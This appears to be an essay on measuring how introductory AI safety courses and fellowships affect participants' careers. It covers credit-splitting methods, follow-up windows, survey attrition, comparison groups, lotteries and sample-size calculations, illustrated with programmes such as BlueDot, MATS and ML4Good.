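A funder deciding whether to keep one programme needs the removal figure. Suppose each programme costs as much as the funder would pay for an eight-point rise. If both are running, closing the course would save that amount but lose ten points, so the funder should keep it, even though its Shapley value is only 6.5. But a funder deciding whether to start both would be paying the equivalent of 16 points for a gain of 15. Each programme can therefore be worth keeping while the other is running, even if the pair was not worth starting.

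*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* defends the removal rule. In its main example, a donor gives $1 million after one organisation introduces her to effective charities and another helps her find them. If the gift depended on the donor and both organisations, each made a difference of $1 million, and so did the three together. On this view, each figure is correct, but adding them up is a mistake.

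Sempere replies that people who each try to maximise their own removal figure can make worse choices as a group. For example, two donors might choose between a joint project worth 15 units and separate projects worth 10 each. The joint project needs both donors, so each can claim all 15 and prefers it, even though the separate projects would produce 20 in total. The Shapley value gives each donor 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so donors who maximise it would choose the separate projects. The defender of the removal rule answers that a donor who counted properly would notice the option of coordinating. But organisers of different programmes often know little about one another's plans, which makes Sempere's worry more realistic.

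The Shapley value also depends on who is counted as a contributor. If the student group could not run without money from Kairos, Kairos would be a third contributor. The same calculation, now over six orders, would give 4.8 points each to the group and Kairos and 5.3 to the course. The course would lose 1.2 points even though it had done nothing differently. Employers, grantmakers and Nadia herself could arguably be counted too.

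For now these arguments are mostly theoretical, because organisers don't know the four probabilities in the example. Nadia's four programmes would require 16, one for every combination. Organisers can count how many of their own participants entered the field, but people who choose both a group and a course are probably keener to begin with. Comparing the 20% for people who did both with the 5% for people who did neither would attribute the effect of that enthusiasm to the programmes.

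### Six months or three years

The outcome window can also determine which programme gets the credit. Suppose the organisers of Nadia's four programmes each check whether she is employed a fixed number of months after their own programme ended.

| Programme | Ended | Months until her job | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student group | December 2022 | 39 | No | No | No | No |
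| Online course | June 2023 | 33 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Part-time research | May 2024 | 22 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full-time fellowship | November 2025 | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With a window of six or 12 months, only the fellowship reports a placement. A short window can therefore have much the same effect as giving all the credit to the last programme. The student group would not report her placement even after three years, although it may have introduced her to the field.

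Published follow-up periods vary about this much. BlueDot's 25% claim uses six months, but its earlier 37% comes from checking its 2022 cohort after about two years, so comparing them can't show whether its courses improved. MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 participants about five months after one of its research extensions. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* proposes checking 18 months after the admission decision, and a reader with experience in global health suggested that measuring faster career progress might take three to five years.

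Running totals understate what recent cohorts will eventually achieve. BlueDot's count of 1,000 graduates in high-impact jobs probably did this. Organisers can avoid the problem by reporting each cohort's results after the same lengths of time. The table below does this for an invented course, as of December 2026. It shows the share of people starting the course who had begun a job in the field by each point.

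| Cohort finished | Starters | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 50 | 2% | 6% | 12% | 16% |
| December 2023 | 100 | 3% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| December 2024 | 200 | 4% | 9% | 16% | Not yet |
| December 2025 | 400 | 5% | 10% | Not yet | Not yet |

If nobody from the 2022 cohort started a job after 36 months, 98 of the 750 people who started the course (13%) have found jobs so far. Each column compares the cohorts after equal time, and in every column each cohort did better than the one before. This could reflect better teaching, stricter admissions or a growing number of jobs. The most recent cohort's latest figure (10%) is lower than that of the cohort that finished in December 2023 (18%), but the most recent cohort has had less time to find jobs.

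Such a table works only if organisers keep everyone who started in the denominator and leave a cell blank until the whole cohort has reached that age. BlueDot starts courses every month, so it could group them by quarter. Organisers should also say whether they are counting people who have ever started a job in the field or those who still have one, because the first count can only rise, while the second falls when people leave.

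Comparing cohorts in this way doesn't remove double counting. To remove it, every programme, not only SPAR, would have to ask applicants which other programmes they had already done.

### Memory, lost contact and old profiles

Waiting longer to survey people gives them time to find jobs, but they may also forget what helped. In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so. It asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Bergal reports that of the 329 respondents, 82 (25%) named a university group and five (2%) named the online AI Safety Fundamentals course that BlueDot grew out of.

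Each person could name four influences, so these percentages are not shares of credit. If everyone named four and the credit were split equally among them, university groups would receive about 6%. Bergal also warns that some respondents came from organisations that do this kind of outreach, and that people may have thought first of programmes funded by the organisation running the survey.

Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS, completed the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, but when Bergal asked what had mattered most in his career, he listed seven influences in order and the course was not among them. The course may have made little difference to him, or he may remember the ideas better than where he first came across them. Asking people a few months after each programme and again years later would help to separate these explanations, because organisers could see which answers had changed.

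Organisers also lose touch with people, for example when students graduate and stop using their university email addresses. Suppose organisers trace 95 of 100 participants after six months and find ten working in AI safety. After three years they can trace only 50, including the same ten. The share of traced participants working in AI safety has risen from 11% to 20%, although nobody else has entered the field. Publishing the number traced at each follow-up would make the problem visible.

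Public profiles help because they usually include start dates. Organisers who look someone up after three years can often work out where that person was after six months or a year and fill in the earlier columns of the table. But people forget to update their profiles, and some later delete short jobs or fellowships.

Missing profiles may also bias results upward. Clay roughly estimated that 80% of fellowship alumni still worked in AI safety. When readers of the same post on another forum asked how he had defined this, he said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". One reader suspected that the alumni Clay could not find were more likely to have left the field and therefore removed the fellowship from their profiles. If Clay found half of all alumni, and 80% of those but only 50% of the rest still worked in the field, the true share would be 65%.

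### Whether three years is too long to wait

In the comments on Yixiong and Parv's account of the Georgia Tech group, a University of Chicago organiser estimated that a very junior student probably needs three or more years to reach an organisation that does good research. The Chicago group gives such students their first research experience, which the organiser thinks can save them about a year. The Georgia Tech group replied that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with them had no previous exposure to research. They thought a first published AI safety paper would shorten the path much more.

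In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the group's forecasters gave a revised median date of mid-2028 for AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. On the Chicago estimate, a student who started in autumn 2026 would reach a research organisation more than a year after that date, and the group has since shortened its forecasts further. The Chicago organiser had given such short timelines a much lower probability than most organisers did, and argued that student groups matter most if there are at least five years left.

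Others reply that students can contribute well before they are ready for a research job. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* recommends directing technically skilled students who would need more than three years to reach that point towards AI governance, where there is less prior work to learn. It suggests they answer government requests for comment, treating each as a small research project. Georgia Tech's group had already tried this with about 12 selected members, who answered two federal requests on AI strategy after roughly three weeks of work.

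Some people get research or policy jobs much sooner. A reply under Bergal's post put the time from first involvement to useful work at less than a year in many cases, including for some university students. Kairos similarly estimated five to nine months for its most promising participants. The Chicago estimate was for students starting with almost no experience, so it could be right even if these shorter estimates are too.

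If a group's purpose includes early contributions, its organisers need to record them separately from jobs. A student who helps answer a government consultation in her first year and then becomes a teacher would not appear in a placement table, however useful her contribution was.

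## What would show that an introductory course changed careers

Organisers can divide credit for a career among programmes only if they know the programmes' total effect. No organiser of an introductory AI safety course appears to have published a reliable estimate of this. BlueDot co-founder Jamie Bernardi described the main difficulty in 2024: "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic". He concluded that organisers will never know which of a participant's later steps the course caused. This is true of any one participant, since nobody can observe the same person both taking the course and missing it. But organisers can estimate the average effect on a group if they compare participants with similar people who didn't take the course and follow both for the same length of time.

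### Keen participants, more jobs and three kinds of effect

Bernardi's point applies to any figure that organisers get by tracking only their own participants. In a survey of MATS alumni, for example, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters, who audited 17 talent programmes in 2026, thought such motivated people were the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. That may be true, but someone might also work unpaid because they could find no other way into the field.

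The number of jobs has also changed. BlueDot's 2022 participants looked for work while the field was growing, so some could have found jobs that didn't exist when they applied to the course. If openings double and the number of keen applicants stays the same, a course could have twice the placement rate of an earlier one without teaching any better.

A comparison group from the same years would have benefited from the same growth. Organisers could then subtract its rise from their own:

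effect = (course group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

The share of BlueDot's 2022 cohort working in the field rose by 31 percentage points, from 5% to 36%. If the share among similar people who did not take the course had risen from 5% to 25%, the course would account for 11 of those points. This estimate assumes that both groups would have entered the field at the same rate without the course, which is doubtful if the people who took it were keener to work in the field.

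A course could bring in someone who would never have entered the field, bring someone in sooner, or help someone do better work in the same career. MATS asked alumni about each of these effects separately for their publications. Of those who answered, 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines a weak answer, "possibly", with a stronger one.

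Checking people's careers at several dates can show whether a course changed their careers or only led them to start sooner. The invented figures below show the share of people who had entered the field by each date.

| Months after the course | Without a course | Course that brings people in 12 months sooner | Course that brings in 40% more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| 24 | 20% | 26% | 28% |
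| 36 | 26% | 29% | 36% |
| 60 | 30% | 30% | 42% |

After one year, the course that only speeds people up has the larger effect, at 10 points compared with 4. After five years its effect has disappeared, while the other course has added 12 points. An organiser who checked only after one year would probably expand the wrong course, unless the next year or two mattered far more than later years. The table doesn't show whether either course improved the quality of people's work. To measure that, organisers would need judges to compare people's work without knowing who had taken the course.

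### What the 17 programmes had published

Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programmes. The audit used AI to find and extract each programme's published findings, and Thomas-Walters then checked every figure against the live page.

| Evidence published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
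| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind the career figures | 2 |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |

Most of these programmes are not introductory. They include research fellowships such as MATS and LASR Labs, policy fellowships such as Horizon, and the ARENA programme for research engineers. BlueDot and the Global Challenges Project's student workshops come closest to an introductory course. Four of the 17 entries are Kairos or programmes it now runs, so the audit covers fewer than 17 independent organisations.

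AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. It was also among the least well funded, with $60,000 to $300,000 a year. Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that its trouble raising money had given it more reason to commission the assessment.

A survey's estimate of how many careers a program changed can depend heavily on the people who don't reply. In Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, four of 24 survey respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply, the share falls to 1.6% of the 249 participants. Arb Research preferred an estimate of 7.9%, equivalent to eight of the 101 participants whose careers it had looked up. That estimate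 relies on the assessors' judgement of who would have succeeded without the camp. Arb Research put the likely rate for future camps at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

ML4Good, which runs free, eight-day residential bootcamps for people who want to work on AI safety, responded to the audit by publishing an assessment it had used in a funding application. According to its programme director, Jack S, the assessment includes a survey response rate, an extrapolation to people who didn't reply, a full cost per outcome and caveats. ML4Good chose its outcome measures after the bootcamps but before surveying alumni. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to follow up rejected applicants for its next cohort.

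A typical ML4Good bootcamp costs about €30,000 and takes about 20 people, or about €1,500 per person. Converting this figure, or BlueDot's £440 per student, into a cost per changed career requires knowing how many careers the programme changed.

ML4Good is well placed to find out, because it could easily compare participants with applicants who were interviewed but didn't get a place. It usually gets 130 to 150 applications per bootcamp and interviews about 40 people, of whom about 20 get in. With around 12 bootcamps a year, that would provide 240 people in each group.

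### Objections to the audit

Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had already carried out several detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS, and had probably done the same for other large grantees. These may be better informed than anything an outsider could write. But another reader pointed out that a grantmaker looks for the best available grant, which is different from measuring what a programme caused. Organisers of other courses also can't learn from unpublished evaluations.

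Kidd's main argument was about speed, because MATS tries to move talented people into AI safety as fast as possible and he thought advanced AI was probably only a few years away. A trial that assigned places at random could waste the time of volunteer mentors, who want to work with the strongest applicants, and its results would take six to 18 months to arrive. Thomas-Walters answered that organisers could use past application scores and public career records without changing any cohort, which is persuasive for a study of past applicants. Kidd's objection to randomising is also much weaker for an introductory course, where facilitators lead groups of newcomers rather than choose individual researchers to supervise.

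A few exceptional people may account for most of a programme's value. Someone who has assessed hundreds of applicants to such programmes, including ML4Good's, said bootcamps were mostly for the best three of about 15 participants, who often achieved more than the other 12 combined. Comparing people just above and below the admission standard would not show how the programme affected those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. If both are right, the top three would achieve the most but owe relatively little of it to the programme.

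Job counts give everyone equal weight, so they don't capture differences in how much value participants produce. If one participant in 60 produced half of a programme's value, a group of 340 would contain only about six such people. A difference of two or three between two groups of this size could easily be chance, yet it would dominate any comparison of their total achievements.

Programmes can also save employers the cost of finding and assessing candidates. Thomas-Walters accepted this point and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. The benefit is probably small for an introductory course that admits most applicants, because employers can infer little from a candidate's admission. Admission to a competitive fellowship is a stronger signal. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, 30 MATS alumni said the programme had strengthened their CV,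 almost as many as the 32 who named better research or technical skills. MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

A stronger CV can help an employer find the best candidate, or it can just decide which of two equally good candidates gets the job. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, and BlueDot thinks about that many people work in the whole field. For each new hire, employers could record whom they would have chosen if that person had not applied, to show how often a programme only changes who gets hired.

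### Looking up the people who didn't get in

At least one similar programme, Future Academy, has followed up the applicants it rejected. It ran from October 2022 to April 2023 and introduced students and people early in their careers to effective altruism, including work on risks from AI. It was more intensive than most introductory courses, with four weekend retreats, coaching and a project. About 400 people applied, 25 got in and 21 finished.

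Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* compares the programme's fellows with the top 30 rejected applicants who were not already highly engaged in effective altruism. The organisers offered each of the 30 a $20 gift card to answer a survey, and 14 replied. Of the fellows who answered, 92% said they had changed their careers in ways they thought would do more good, compared with 71% of the rejected applicants who replied.

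Without the comparison, organisers might have credited the programme with most of the 92%. The 21-point gap is a much better starting point, but it is still weak evidence of the programme's effect. The 71% is ten rejected applicants out of 14, so the figure for all 30 could be anything from 33% to 87%. If the 92% was 12 fellows out of 13, for example, chance would produce a gap at least as large about one time in three. The rejected applicants may also have started with less ambitious plans, and Impact Academy surveyed them only at the end. It acknowledged that it could have assessed them much more rigorously and that its conclusions could easily change within six months.

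The staff also scored each person's expected contribution through their career, and the rejected applicants' final score was 40% lower than the fellows'. As in BlueDot's 2022 count, the staff knew who had attended. Even so, if the two groups had been equally promising at the start, the fellows would have reached 60% of their final score without the programme.

Thomas-Walters recommends a stricter version, a regression discontinuity design. Organisers rank applicants by score and compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it. Because those two groups are nearly alike, a sudden change in later careers at the cut-off is probably an effect of the programme. The method needs consistent scores and many applicants near the cut-off, and it fails if organisers move the cut-off to admit someone they like.

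This method suits a large, selective fellowship better than most introductory courses. The German organisers accepted nearly everyone, so they had hardly any rejected applicants to study. BlueDot's 2022 round left only 108 people without an offer, and some of them may have scored far below the cut-off. Other organisers, such as Future Academy, turn people away because they already know too much, and these people may do better afterwards than those who got in.

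BlueDot could still learn something by looking up all 108. If it found that 27 of them (25%) were working in AI safety in January 2024, the difference from the accepted group would be 11 points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 21). That estimate would be rough and could include the effect of choosing better applicants, but it would be strong evidence against crediting the course with the whole 31-point rise.

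### Lotteries, waiting lists and new groups

If organisers assign places at random, applicants who get a place and those who don't should differ only by chance, apart from the course itself. A course with too many suitable applicants could admit the strongest as usual and hold a lottery for the borderline ones. Some readers of the audit thought it would be unfair to leave a promising applicant's place to chance. Others replied that organisers' rankings are often unreliable near the cut-off, and that a lottery can be fair if applicants know about it in advance. Most applicants who missed out on an introductory course could take a later round, so the lottery would do them fairly little harm.

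With a random waiting list, every accepted applicant gets a place, but a randomly chosen half start now and the rest start six months later. Until the second group starts, comparing the two groups can show whether the course affects early steps, such as applying for a research programme. After two years, everyone will have had the chance to take the course, so comparing who has a job would show only the effect of taking it six months earlier.

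A student group with places for everyone could instead randomise its invitations, emailing a random half of the university's computer science students and leaving the other half to find the course themselves. Organisers would have to follow everyone on both lists, including the many students who ignored the email, because comparing only the people who joined would bring back the problem of prior interest.

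This test needs a lot of students because an email won't change most people's careers. Suppose 20% of invited students take the course, 5% of the others find it themselves, and taking it raises a student's chance of entering the field from 2% to 12%. Then 4% of the invited students and 2.5% of the others would enter the field. Dividing that 1.5-point difference by the 15-point difference in attendance gives the course's effect of ten points. But detecting the 1.5-point difference would take about 2,200 students in each half.

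Kairos and the AI Safety Seeding Initiative could also stagger the launch of new groups. By the Initiative's count, 63 of the top 100 US universities have no group. Organisers could collect sign-ups from interested students at all 63, then start groups at about half of the universities, chosen at random, and at the rest a year later. The early sign-ups would give organisers a list of similar students to follow at the universities that had to wait.

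### Comparison groups that also take courses

Applicants who don't get a place can still do the readings online, join a local group or get into a later round. Of the 14 rejected applicants who replied to Future Academy, four (29%) had done something similar. If a similar programme works equally well, the measured difference shrinks:

measured difference = effect of the course × (share of the course group who take it − share of the comparison group who take something similar)

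If everyone in the first group takes the course and 29% of the second group take an equivalent, a true effect of ten percentage points will be measured as about seven. The measured effect will be smaller still if some people who are offered a place never attend.

Whether organisers should correct for this depends on the decision they face. BlueDot may want to know what *AGI Strategy* adds when many other courses already exist, which calls for the smaller figure. A funder deciding whether to support introductory courses at all needs the larger figure, which organisers could better estimate by asking both groups which courses and readings they have completed.

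### How many people each test needs

Researchers usually plan a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. They also usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who reach the outcome. The factor of 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level.

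| Outcome | With the course | Without it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the field | 37% | 27% | 340 |
| The same, if 29% of the comparison group take an equivalent course | 37% | 30% | 680 |
| Working in the field | 5% | 3% | 1,500 |
| Applied to a research programme | 30% | 15% | 120 |

BlueDot's 2022 round had 342 people with offers, which is enough for the first row, but only 108 without, which is far too few. With those numbers, it would have had only about an even chance of detecting a true difference between 37% and 27%. ML4Good's 240 people with offers and 240 without would also be too few after one year but would be enough after two.

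The third row is probably more realistic for a student group. Georgia Tech had 359 applications to its introductory courses in 2025–26. Even if it had assigned every place by lottery, it would have needed more than eight years at that rate to reach 3,000 people, and by then the course, the students and the job market would all have changed.

Pooling results across groups would make this much quicker. If 78 groups each recruited 30 newcomers a semester and randomly put half of them on a waiting list, they would have 1,170 people in each half after one semester and 2,340 after two. The groups would also need to agree on what counts as working in AI safety before anyone looked at the results, so that no group could choose a definition that suited its own alumni.

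Staggering whole groups requires more people, because students at one university share teachers, friends and local employers. Researchers multiply the required number by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of students per university and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between universities. With 30 students each and ρ at 0.05, the multiplier is 2.45. Half of the 63 universities would supply about 930 students, worth roughly 380 independent people. That would be enough to tell 37% from 27%, but nowhere near enough to tell 5% from 3%.

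BlueDot may be large enough to run the test alone. At 100 applications a day, it would receive 36,500 a year. If it used a lottery to decide which of a borderline tenth to admit, each group would have about 1,800 people, enough to distinguish a career-change rate of 5% from one of 3% if few of them took other courses. BlueDot would learn only about borderline applicants, but these are the people it would admit if it expanded.

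### Applications as an early result

The last row of the table needs the fewest people because applications are more common than careers in the field and the assumed difference is larger. Suppose 14% of people who apply to a research programme later enter the field, and 1% of those who don't apply. If a course doubles the share who apply from 15% to 30%, it will also raise the share who enter the field from about 3% to 5%. Organisers could detect the change in applications with 120 people in each group, but they would need 1,500 in each group and several years to detect the change in careers.

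This is a simple version of the surrogate index. Researchers first use older data to learn how early results predict later ones, then apply that relationship to the early results of a new trial. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, by Bernard, Lee and Wang, tests the method in a wide range of randomised trials. BlueDot could use its 2022 cohort for the first step, by checking whether people who applied to research programmes soon after the course were more likely to be in the field two years later.

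The prediction fails if the course changes what an application means. A facilitator who tells everyone to apply to SPAR could easily double the number of applications, but the extra applicants might be less prepared and succeed less often than the 14% who did before. Counting acceptances would partly solve this, but acceptances are much rarer, so the trial would need to be larger.

An early measure can also miss part of a course's effect. Someone might go straight from an introductory course to a policy job without applying to a research programme, or use what they learned years later. Bernard and colleagues compare estimates with the eventual outcomes of the trials they study. Organisers could do the same by following a sample of both groups for five years, using the early results to improve the course in the meantime.
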